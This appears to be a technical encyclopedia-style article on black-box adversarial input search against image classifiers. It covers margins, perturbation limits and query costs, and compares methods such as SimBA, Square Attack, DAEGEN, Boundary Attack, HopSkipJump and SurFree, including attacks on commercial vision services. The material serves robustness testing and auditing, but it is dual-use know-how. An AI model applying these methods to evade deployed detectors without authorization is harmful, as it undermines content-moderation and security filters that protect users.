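# Black-box adversarial input generation by guided mutation: choosing which positions of an input to change, and how to change them

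## What it means to search for a model's errors through queries alone

Black-box adversarial input generation finds inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong, using only the model's outputs. The searcher submits an input and reads the output, but never sees the model's weights or training data. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries allowed is the query budget. In guided mutation, the search starts from a seed input, which is a real input that the model normally handles correctly. The searcher changes the seed in a few places, submits the mutated input, keeps the change if a score improves, and repeats. Software testers use much the same method, called fuzzing, on ordinary programs.

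Models were vulnerable to adversarial inputs before deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cites work from 2004 that found such inputs for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that deep networks for image recognition had the same weakness, and named these inputs "adversarial examples". Researchers have since developed most search methods on images, which also make the definitions easiest to illustrate.

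### Classifiers, errors and the margin

A classifier maps an input to a list of scores, one per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the input as a list x of n numbers and the output as a list F(x) of m scores, each between 0 and 1 and together summing to 1. The model's decision is the class with the highest score. A grey image of h by w pixels is a list of hw brightness values, and a colour image has three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each changeable entry in the list is a position. In a text the positions are words or characters, and in a program file they are bytes.

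An adversarial example is an input x′ that the model misclassifies even though it is close to an input x that the model classifies correctly. An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted search accepts only one, chosen in advance. The targeted search is harder because, on ImageNet for example, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, only one of the 999 wrong classes counts as success. In both cases, closeness is a proxy for the correct class staying the same. If a person would also call an altered stop sign a yield sign, then the model isn't wrong to classify it as one.

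Suppose a model returns 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck on a photograph of a cat. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.45. A mutated input with scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 is still classified as a cat, but its margin is only 0.15, so the mutation brought the input closer to an error. A margin below zero means an error. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting models against this kind of search, defines the task as starting from a correctly classified seed and finding, in at most n queries, an input that has a negative margin and stays within a given perturbation limit. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses a slight variant, the largest score minus the second largest. The two measures are equal as long as the model is right, but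 the variant never drops below zero, so anyone using it also has to check the label to detect an error.

### Three ways to limit the perturbation

The perturbation is the total difference between the mutated input and its seed. Researchers usually measure its size in one of three ways:

- l0 is the number of positions that differ.
- l2 is the Euclidean length of the difference: square the change at each position, add up the squares and take the root.
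- l-infinity is the largest change at any single position.

Suppose a seed has four grey pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Raising the second pixel to 0.8 and lowering the fourth to 0.5 gives changes of 0.3 and −0.4, so l0 (the number of changed positions) is 2, l2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and l-infinity (the size of the largest change) is 0.4. Brightening all four seed pixels by 0.1 instead gives an l0 of 4, an l2 of 0.2 and an l-infinity of 0.1. Only the first perturbation meets an l0 limit of 2, and only the second meets an l-infinity limit of 0.1. A search built for one limit can therefore be nearly useless under another. Under an l0 limit, the search mainly has to choose which positions to change, whereas under an l-infinity limit it can change every position at once and has to choose whether to raise or lower each value.

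Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel as one changed unit if any of its three values differs, whereas some other l0 methods count each colour value separately. "Ten positions" can therefore mean ten pixels or as few as four. Carlini and Wagner also concede that none of the three numbers matches human perception perfectly. In one extreme case, they got an ImageNet network to misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that people can't see but that can have a very large l0 count.

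### Who can see what

With white-box access, the searcher has the model and can compute gradients. From a single gradient, the searcher learns how fast the score would change if the value at each position changed. The company that trained the model has this access, and so does anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights.

A searcher without access to the model's internals works only from its outputs. Under score-based access, the model returns class probabilities or other numbers with each answer. Under label-only access, it returns only its decision. The NIST taxonomy classes both as "black-box", but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes access to a language model's sampling probabilities as "grey-box", a level above plain querying.

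Among outside testers, a developer testing a purchased model has the best position. The supplier may keep the weights, but the developer has permission to query, a set of test inputs with known answers, and often the scores. Outside auditors tend to have less. Casper and colleagues found that, according to the public record, voluntary external audits of leading AI systems had mainly consisted of querying. They consider this insufficient, partly because there are so many possible inputs that auditors must use rules of thumb to pick the relevant ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum an auditor should get, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. The two views are compatible, and under either one, an audit depends heavily on how well the auditor chooses the queries.

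An attacker may also have to query a paid service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes what such services returned at the time. Clarifai's detector for indecent images gave a probability for every picture, and after the first 2,500 predictions it cost at least $2.40 per thousand. Google's Cloud Vision gave scores for a handful of top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos gave labels without scores.

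Ilyas and colleagues also measured how many more queries an attack needs when the model returns less information. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet network, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all class probabilities available, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. At Clarifai's rate, the first would cost roughly $28 per image and the last roughly $6,500.

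These figures are old, and both kinds of search now need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives up to tens of thousands for label-only attacks. The counts come from different goals and limits, so they support only a rough comparison. The gap matters in practice because many deployed applications return only a label, which is why *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) calls label-only access the most practical setting to study.

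Real attackers may not use optimised query searches at all. Vassilev and colleagues retell a case study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without running an optimiser. Published query counts are therefore better evidence of what a patient attacker could do than of typical attacks.

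### Why nobody can try every change

Trying every possible change to an input would take far too many queries, even with few choices at each position. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) considers only two choices per position, up or down by the full allowance, but p positions still give 2^p combinations. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, is 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 colour values, so the number of combinations has 925 digits. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which gives a number with more than 45,000 digits. A billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have covered the combinations for only about 88 colour values, or 29 pixels.

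Exhaustive search is impractical even under a tight l0 limit. Changing one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image to any of its 255 other levels gives 783,360 possibilities, which a determined tester could try. Changing two gives about 307 billion. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) quote Google's price at the time as $1.50 per thousand image queries. At that price, testing every two-value change to one image would cost about $460 million.

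Searching through queries alone is feasible because the searcher needs to find only one error. Guo and colleagues observe that nearly every natural image seems to have adversarial examples close by, so the searcher can look within a small volume around the seed, which contains many acceptable answers. A mutated input with a negative margin shows that the seed has an adversarial example nearby, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

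### Two other black-box routes

Alternatively, the searcher can build adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model they fully control. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, collected a remote model's labels for a small set of images and trained a surrogate on them. They then used the surrogate's gradients to make new images in the directions where its output changed fastest, had the remote model label those too, and retrained. After several rounds, they built adversarial examples on the surrogate with white-box methods and submitted them to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, and models at Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Success depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are, as *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes, and the searcher cannot inspect the target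 to find out. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target had a defence from 2020. Using robustly trained surrogates recovered only 6.49 percentage points on average across the attacks and targets they tried.

The other option is to estimate the missing gradient from queries. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) raises one position by a tiny amount h, queries, lowers it by h, queries again, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. This finite difference approximates the slope at that position. Each position takes two queries, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 on the 299-by-299 images of the Inception-v3 network. An attack may need hundreds of gradients, so *ZOO* updates only a small batch of positions at a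 time. Ilyas and colleagues instead nudged the whole image along random directions and averaged the results, which is how they reached their figure of 11,550 queries. Moon and colleagues object that such attacks remain sensitive to step sizes and decay rates, which are awkward to tune when every trial uses up queries.

### Searching by comparison

Guided mutation does not use the slope. The searcher changes the input, queries the model with the result, and compares the new score with the current input's score. Javeri and colleagues write the simplest version as a difference, f(x + μu) − f(x), where f is their version of the margin, u is a randomly drawn direction and μ is the size of the step. The searcher keeps the change if the difference is negative and discards it otherwise. Each comparison takes one new query, because the searcher already knows f(x).

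A comparison provides much less information than a gradient, so it is not obvious that comparisons alone can guide a search. Guo and colleagues argue that if the boundary between right and wrong answers is close, the search does not need a precise direction to reach it. This approach relies on an assumption about how the model behaves near the seed, and how well it works depends on four choices.

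- The score is the number, computed from the model's output, that ranks one mutated input above another.
- The choice of positions settles where in the input the next change falls.
- The choice of values settles what the searcher writes there.
- The acceptance rule decides whether the mutated input replaces the current one.

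## The basic loop, step by step

With those four choices left open, the whole search fits in ten lines.

```
current = seed
best = margin(seed)                       # one query
while queries remain:
    pick a position i
    pick a new value v, within the perturbation limit
    trial = current, with v written at position i
    m = margin(trial)                     # one query
    if m < 0: stop and return trial       # an error
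    if m < best: current = trial, best = m
report that no error turned up
```

Here "trial" is the mutated input. The search carries only the current input and its score from one round to the next. A discarded change uses as many queries as a kept one, and *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers parts of an image with rectangles, notes that in practice each query adds a delay, incurs a fee and may count against a rate limit. The loop checks for an error before it compares scores, so the search stops at its first success without trying to improve on it.

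The scheme is much older than adversarial examples. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) base *Square Attack* on it and trace it to work by Rastrigin in 1963. They note that its variants differ mainly in how they draw the random change. Javeri and colleagues call the keep-only-if-better rule hill climbing and describe it as common in query attacks. To keep the input within the perturbation limit, Andriushchenko and colleagues add the change first and then clip the result, both to the limit and to the valid range of pixel values. A pixel at 0.95 on the 0-to-1 scale can therefore rise by only 0.05, even where the limit is 0.1.

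### Eight positions, worked by hand

In this example, the model's margin is a weighted sum of eight input values plus a constant. The weights are 4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the searcher doesn't know them. The seed has a margin of 1.5, and each position may move up or down by 0.2. Raising a position by 0.2 changes the margin by 0.2 times its weight, so raising position 1 adds 0.8 and raising position 2 subtracts 0.6.

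Suppose the searcher draws the positions in the order 5, 3, 8, 1, 6, 2. At each one they try up first, and try down only if up did not help. Leaving out the query on the seed, the search runs like this:

| Position | Weight | Margin after moving up | Margin after moving down | Kept | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | down | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.00 | down | 4 |
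| 8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.98 | down | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.78 | 0.18 | down | 8 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.08 | not tried | up | 9 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.52 | not tried | up | 10 |

The tenth query finds an error, with six positions changed. The changes at positions 5, 8 and 6 were unnecessary. They took half the queries and together lowered the margin by only 0.22, so resetting them would leave it at −0.30, which is still an error.

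This order is fairly typical. Averaged over all 40,320 orders, the search takes 9.4 queries and changes 5.8 positions. The best order starts with positions 1, 2 and 4, and takes four queries and three changes. Any order that leaves position 1 until last takes thirteen queries and changes all eight positions.

A more careful searcher first tests each position separately by raising it, noting the margin and putting it back. After eight queries, they know that raising position 1 adds 0.8 to the margin, raising position 2 subtracts 0.6, raising position 3 adds 0.4, and so on down to a change of 0.02 for position 8. They then lower position 1, raise position 2 and lower position 3 in a single step. The ninth query returns a margin of 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is an error with three changes. Two changes would not be enough, because the best pair subtracts only 1.4.

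The careful searcher used nine queries and the first searcher used ten, but the comparison isn't quite even. The careful searcher never tested a downward move, relying on the fact that in a linear model, lowering a position does exactly the opposite of raising it. The first searcher could have used the same fact to skip every downward query and finish in six. If neither relies on it, the careful searcher also has to test the downward move at the five positions where moving up made things worse, for a total of fourteen.

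| | Random order | Measuring first |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher infers the downward effect | 6 queries, 6 changes | 9 queries, 3 changes |
| Searcher tests the downward effect | 10 queries, 6 changes | 14 queries, 3 changes |

On equal terms, measuring first takes three or four extra queries and halves the number of changes. How much this helps depends on which norm is limited. The perturbation's l0 norm falls from 6 to 3 and its l2 norm from 0.49 to 0.35, but its l-infinity norm stays at 0.2, so the extra queries don't help under an l-infinity limit.

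Larger inputs also take more queries to measure. Measuring each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image once takes 3,072 queries, before the searcher has kept any change. Guo and colleagues, who take positions in random order, needed an average of 322 queries for a complete attack on a CIFAR-10 model.

### What the linear model hides

In the example, the effects of separate changes add up, but in image networks they generally don't. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the changed pixels of an adversarial example do not contribute independently. Some groups of pixels have a larger effect together than their members have separately, while in other groups the pixels reduce each other's effects. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) defines the interaction of two changes as their joint effect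 minus the sum of their separate effects. Under a simplifying assumption, the paper proves that all the pairwise interactions in a perturbation δ add up to δᵀHδ, where the matrix H describes the attacked function's curvature. The sum is zero for a linear function, which has no curvature.

A small addition to the example shows why this matters for choosing positions. Add the term −10·d₁·d₂ to the margin, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes at positions 1 and 2. Each measurement on the seed changes only one position, so the new term is zero and the eight measured effects stay the same. But lowering position 1 and raising position 2 together now adds 0.4 to the margin, so the careful searcher's final query returns 0.1 instead of the expected −0.3. They have to raise position 4 as well, which brings the margin to −0.1 but takes one more query and one more change. The random-order search still finishes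 in ten queries. It tests position 2 after position 1 has already changed, so the result includes the interaction and comes to −0.12. The loop always compares against the current input, so it doesn't rely on measurements from the seed, which go out of date as the input changes.

A greedy search also cannot get stuck on the linear model, because every position has one direction that lowers the margin, whatever changes have been made elsewhere. On an ImageNet network, Guo and colleagues found that raising or lowering a randomly chosen colour value reduced the probability of the correct class for only 73% of values. On such a network, a greedy search can therefore arrive at an input that no single change improves, even if some pair of changes would.

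It is harder to establish how often that happens. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) uses a loop much like the one above. It picks a random colour value, raises it by a fixed step, keeps the change if the score does not get worse, and stops at the model's first error. A second phase then shrinks the changes one by one, each as far as possible while the model still makes the error. Repeated runs on the same image ended with different perturbations of different quality. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima, meaning solutions that small adjustments cannot improve.

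Their conclusion may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The eight-position search also ends with different sets of changes depending on the order, even though its model is linear and has no bad optima. The shrinking phase would not remove the difference, because it stops as soon as the input reaches the decision boundary, and the changes it handles first shrink the most. Guo and colleagues found colour values that they could not improve in either direction, which is more direct evidence that real models do not behave linearly.

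### DAEGEN, the loop with almost nothing added

*Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) presents nearly the simplest form of the loop. Its tool, DAEGEN, sets a random pixel to a random value from 0 to 255 and keeps the change only if the score rises. It doesn't rank positions, use a fixed step size or keep a record of what it has tried. Its score is unusual because DAEGEN queries two models trained for the same task and looks for an input on which they disagree.

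For a seed x and a mutated input x′, the score is

Ω(x, x′) = |f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖₂

The first term is the difference between the two models' outputs. The second is the l2 distance from the seed, multiplied by a constant c that sets how much the distance counts. Suppose two models give a photograph of a duck probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88 for "duck", so the seed scores 0.02. A mutation changes one colour value from 149 to 200, which is 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.81. With c at 0.1, the new score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, so DAEGEN keeps the change. Matos Júnior and colleagues do not report the value of c they used.

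The DAEGEN paper also defines the first term inconsistently. In one place it is the distance between the two full lists of class scores, and in another it is the difference between the probabilities that the models give to one label. Elsewhere, the paper describes DAEGEN as needing only each model's top class and its probability. Taken literally, that last version would give a score of zero to two models that were each 95% sure of different answers, although they disagree completely.

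Searching for disagreement between models works even when nobody knows the right answer. If a picture has one correct label and two models give different ones, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't identify which one, and the search misses any input that gets the same wrong label from both.

Drawing values from the whole range leads to large changes. The background of a handwritten digit is black, so a random value there is on average half the scale away from the original. In a test on MNIST digits, with 50,000 queries allowed per seed, DAEGEN found a disagreement every time, but the average l2 distance was 6.7. Two white-box tools, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, stayed below that in three of the four configurations tested, but succeeded less often. Matos Júnior and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.6 between the number of queries and the distance. That fits how the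 loop works, since a longer search usually keeps more changes and DAEGEN never removes the unnecessary ones.

### How far to trust DAEGEN's results

The main comparison, against SimBA (Guo and colleagues) and TREMBA, used 100 ImageNet photographs, five well-known networks and a limit of 10,000 queries. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) introduced TREMBA, which trains a network to generate perturbations against surrogate models, then uses its queries to search among the perturbations that network can produce.

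| Method | Success rate | Average queries | Average l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAEGEN | 99.2% | 950 | 5.9 |
| SimBA | 73.1% | 559 | 3.1 |
| TREMBA | 76.9% | 424 | 11.2 |

DAEGEN's query count is impressively low for such a crude method. On an ImageNet picture of the usual size, 950 queries can try at most 0.6% of the colour values. The true count may be higher, however, because every DAEGEN step queries two models, and Matos Júnior and colleagues do not make clear whether 950 covers both.

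The success rates are much less informative than they look, because "success" here means that two models give different answers. DAEGEN searches for such a disagreement and stops when it finds one. SimBA and TREMBA each attacked one model and stopped at its first error. The experimenters then gave the resulting input to a second model, and counted the attack as a failure if that model made the same mistake. Matos Júnior and colleagues acknowledge that SimBA and TREMBA were not designed to find disagreements.

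SimBA and TREMBA both do far better on their own task. Guo and colleagues report that SimBA fooled an ImageNet network on 98.6% of seeds, averaging 1,665 queries. Huang and Zhang report a 100% success rate for TREMBA on four of the same five networks, with averages between 61 and 183 queries.

The scoring especially penalizes TREMBA, which is designed to find perturbations that carry over between models. Its two lowest rates, 48.6% and 44.5%, come from attacking VGG16 and checking on VGG19, and the reverse. The two networks are closely related, and VGG16 was one of the surrogates Huang and Zhang used to train their generator. Without that pair, TREMBA's average rises to 80.3%. A fairer test would have given SimBA the disagreement score or let it continue until the two models differed. Either change would have separated the merit of DAEGEN's search from that of its goal.

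The l2 column also mixes results obtained under different limits. TREMBA works under an l-infinity limit, which in Huang and Zhang's experiments normally let it change each colour value by up to 0.03125. Changing every value by that amount gives an l2 of 12.1, so an average of 11.2 is to be expected from a method that does nothing to keep l2 small.

The results table in the DAEGEN paper gives the dataset as MNIST, while the text gives it as ImageNet. The MNIST label is almost certainly a mistake, because SimBA's code could not process MNIST images, according to the text, and averaging the breakdown for the five ImageNet networks reproduces the 73.1% and 76.9% exactly.

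Later work supports the idea that fooling one model and making two models disagree are different tasks. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Tian and colleagues that only 18 of 10,000 adversarial inputs for MNIST made two models differ, and it excludes adversarial inputs from its own study for that reason. The contrast with SimBA's 73.1% suggests that the rate depends heavily on the models compared.

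DAEGEN's own rate probably depends on the models as well. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes a tool that searches for inputs that a compressed model classifies differently from the original. In one experiment, its developers replaced their score with the difference between the two models' probabilities, which is nearly the same as DAEGEN's first term. That version succeeded 83.14% of the time on average over 21 pairs of models. The developers considered this poor and attributed it to losing the part of their score that favors inputs that bring the models into new states.

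## The score that tells the search whether it is getting closer

Each round of the search compares two numbers, so the choice of number determines which changes survive. For an untargeted search, the simplest candidates are the margin and the probability of the correct class, both of which the search tries to lower. With only two classes they always agree, because the margin is then twice the probability minus one. With three or more they can disagree, as two possible mutations of the earlier cat photograph show:

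| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Mutation A | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Mutation B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Mutation A lowers the probability of the correct class, "cat", by 0.04 and that of its nearest rival, "dog", by 0.07, so the margin between them grows by 0.03. A search that tries to lower the probability of "cat" keeps A and discards B, while a search that tries to lower the margin keeps B and discards A.

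The margin has the advantage of reaching zero exactly where the error begins. The probability of the correct class has no such threshold. With three classes, "cat" still wins with 0.34 if the other two get 0.33 each, and on ImageNet a class can win with barely more than 0.001. Andriushchenko and colleagues minimise the margin in their untargeted attacks, while Guo and colleagues lower that probability.

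A third common score, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of a class's probability. A search that only compares candidates' scores makes the same choices with cross-entropy as with the probability itself, because taking a logarithm preserves the order of the probabilities. Cross-entropy does make a difference to methods that use the size of the gap between scores, such as gradient estimation.

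Taking logarithms of the probabilities before subtracting them can change which of two inputs has the smaller margin. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, describes one that subtracts log probabilities, which is equivalent to comparing ratios. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.31 for the top two classes give a smaller margin than 0.50 and 0.40 (0.09 against 0.10) but a larger ratio (1.29 against 1.25). Both versions of the margin reach zero at the same inputs, but the search can take different routes to them.

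In a targeted search, the natural score is the negative probability of the target class. Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried a reversed margin, the highest score of any other class minus the target's, and found that it wasted queries. They suspect that the highest-scoring rival keeps changing, so successive changes to the image partly cancel out, especially with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They switched to cross-entropy on the target class, which ranks images exactly as the target's probability does. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05, their targeted attack on the Inception-v3 network succeeded on every image and averaged 4,584 queries, compared with 197 for the untargeted attack.

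Other goals need other scores. DAEGEN uses the disagreement between two models, and software testing can use the amount of new program behaviour that an input triggers.

### Paying for distance, or forbidding it

A hard limit on the perturbation rules out inputs too far from the seed, but within the limit, distance does not affect the score. A penalty instead lowers the score as distance increases, as in DAEGEN's formula, which subtracts c times the l2 distance.

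An l2 penalty affects early changes more than later ones. Suppose each change moves a different position by 0.2. The first change adds 0.2 to the l2 distance, so the search keeps it only if it improves the rest of the score by more than 0.2c. The twenty-fifth raises the distance from 0.98 to 1.00, so it needs only about a tenth of that improvement. If c is too high, the search may never leave the seed, and if it is too low, the result may be further from the seed than wanted. The right value depends on the model, and finding it takes queries.

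A hard limit avoids this tuning and lets the search make the largest allowed change from the start. Andriushchenko and colleagues do this by keeping the perturbation at the edge of the limit in every round. However, the result shows only that an error exists within the limit, not how close the nearest one is. They note that attacks that look for the smallest perturbation need significantly more queries.

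### Where the score goes flat

A score guides the search only if it shows small improvements, which probabilities very near 0 or 1 can hide. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe this problem in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, using the example of defensive distillation, an early defence. A network's last step turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The defender divides the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards, so the logits are T times as large in use and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

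Suppose T is 100 and the logit for "cat" leads the logit for "dog" by 2 during training. In use, the lead is 200, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. A mutation that halves the lead raises that probability to about 10⁻⁴³. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 both before and after the mutation, so the loop discards a large improvement. The defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it returned to almost 100% when attackers used the logits directly.

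Rounding has a similar effect. In the eight-position example, rounding the model's outputs to one decimal place would hide the 0.02 change in margin from raising position 8 and the 0.04 change at position 7. Ten such improvements together would be visible, but a loop that keeps a change only if it improves the score would reject each one. Some defenders deliberately alter their scores to mislead a search.

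Many services return scores only for the top few classes. An untargeted search can still compute the margin if the list has at least two classes, but with only one it gets the probability of the correct class and not of its rival. A targeted search is harder, because the target class is usually missing from the list for the seed input, which leaves no score to improve.

Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting from an image of the target class. They alternate between moving the image as close to the seed as they can while keeping the target in the list, and raising the target's score. They used this method for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) starts instead from an image that the service labels as no object. The attack lowers that label's score until the label drops out of the list, then picks one of the listed labels as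 its target and raises that label's score.

When a service returns no scores, the searcher can build one from labels. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the current image many times and use the target's average rank over these noisy copies. If the service returns only the top label, the score is the share of copies that get the target label. For example, if the target is "truck" and 31 of 50 copies get that label, the score is 0.62. This estimate takes 50 queries and has a standard error of about 0.07, so it can't reliably detect an improvement of 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many copies, which largely explains their median of 2.7 million queries.

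### Starting from the error

Most label-only methods search towards the seed instead of away from it. They start from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it is from the seed, and move closer to the seed while the error persists. The score is the distance to the seed, which the searcher can calculate without querying the model. Each query only checks whether the model still makes the error.

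Brendel and colleagues introduced this approach for large image models with the Boundary Attack. An untargeted search starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, and a targeted one from any image of the target class. Each round has two parts:

1. Take a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the seed, and check that the error persists.
2. If it does, take a small step towards the seed and check again.

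The search adjusts the size of both its sideways steps and its steps towards the seed as it goes. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways step, about half of the sideways steps should land on the wrong-answer side. A much lower share means the sideways step is too long. The search ends when the steps towards the seed have shrunk to almost nothing.

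On the ResNet-50 network, the perturbations were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but the search averaged 1.2 million queries per image. In one example, about 10,000 queries were enough for a rougher result, an image that looked to people like the tiger cat in the seed but that the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, since it never uses the model's probabilities. Calculated from the median squared distances, the defence increased the distance to a misclassified input by about 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the results fairly similar, which is reasonable given that gradient attacks failed almost completely, though 52% is not negligible. Commercial models were harder to attack. In tests on Clarifai's brand and celebrity detectors, the mean squared change for most images was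 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as in the best cases.

### Estimating a direction from yes-or-no answers

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although failures also show where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them. It first runs a binary search between the current image and the seed to find a point almost on the boundary. From that point it tries about 100 tiny random steps. It adds up the steps that produce the error and subtracts those that don't, which gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly into the error region. It then moves in that direction, shortening the step as needed until the new image still produces the error, and runs the next binary search towards the seed.

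The estimate works only near the boundary, where both answers are common. Further away, nearly all the answers are the same, so they give no information about direction.

Even at the boundary the estimate is poor. If the boundary is flat, a single random direction in an ImageNet picture's 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the best one, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Combining 100 answers raises that to about 0.02, which is still 89 degrees off. The tenfold improvement nevertheless makes a large difference. On 100 ImageNet pictures, Chen and colleagues measured these median l2 distances to the seed:

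| Queries | Boundary Attack, any error | HopSkipJump, any error | Boundary Attack, target class | HopSkipJump, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For scale, an l2 distance of 10, spread evenly over such a picture, changes each colour value by 0.026. After 20,000 queries, the targeted search was still further from the seed than the untargeted one had been after 1,000. Chen and colleagues point out that a targeted search may get stuck in a bad local minimum if it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

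### Random directions without an estimate

While HopSkipJump is estimating a direction, the distance to the seed doesn't fall. *SurFree*, by Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, skips the estimates and uses its queries to try more directions. It draws a random direction at right angles to the line between the current image and the seed, then searches the plane containing both for a misclassified image closer to the seed.

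Within that plane, SurFree tries points on the circle whose diameter runs from the current image to the seed. A point at an angle θ from the current image, measured at the seed, is cos θ times as far from the seed as the current image is. Moving by 30 degrees therefore cuts the distance by 13%, and moving by 10 degrees by 1.5%. If the boundary is flat, an error at one angle guarantees an error at every smaller angle on the same side, so a binary search can find the largest angle that works. SurFree tries three angles on each side, largest first, and drops the direction if all six fail.

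Maho and colleagues compared the methods on 350 ImageNet pictures, giving each method the same starting point. The table shows how often each got within an l2 distance of 10. QEBA and GeoDA are two other methods that estimate a direction.

| Queries | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 32% | 25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 46% | 52% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 69% | 70% | 40% |

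QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 queries its average distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree. Estimating a direction therefore gives better results only when the attack can make more queries.

Part of SurFree's early lead comes from how it chooses search directions. It builds them from wave-like patterns in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels instead of changing pixels independently. This cut its average distance at 1,000 queries from 17.20 to 10.22. HopSkipJump did not use such patterns. QEBA and GeoDA use patterns that span the whole picture, and when SurFree did the same, its lead lasted only about 800 queries.

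Other methods compare directions by how far the searcher must go from the seed along each one to reach an error. Finding that distance exactly takes a binary search for every direction. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests two directions at the same distance. If only one produces an error, that direction is better, and the comparison has taken two queries. If both or neither produce an error, the searcher must try another distance.

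### Reaching a chosen class in 2026

In targeted label-only search, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores each direction by how far the input must move along it before the model returns the target class. A direction moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, r, and the score is the smallest r that reaches the target class. But many directions never reach it, so their scores are infinite and give no guidance on how to improve.

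One remedy is to take the direction from a real picture of the target class, raising each colour value that is higher in that picture than in the seed and lowering the others. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions taken from pictures of other classes. GuidedRay rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the picture to produce many directions, and tests each with a single query. Once a direction works, GuidedRay flips blocks of it between up and down, keeping each flip that makes r smaller.

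The table shows the share of 1,000 images on which the search reached a randomly chosen class within the limit, starting from one picture of that class. It compares the search with the best of five earlier methods.

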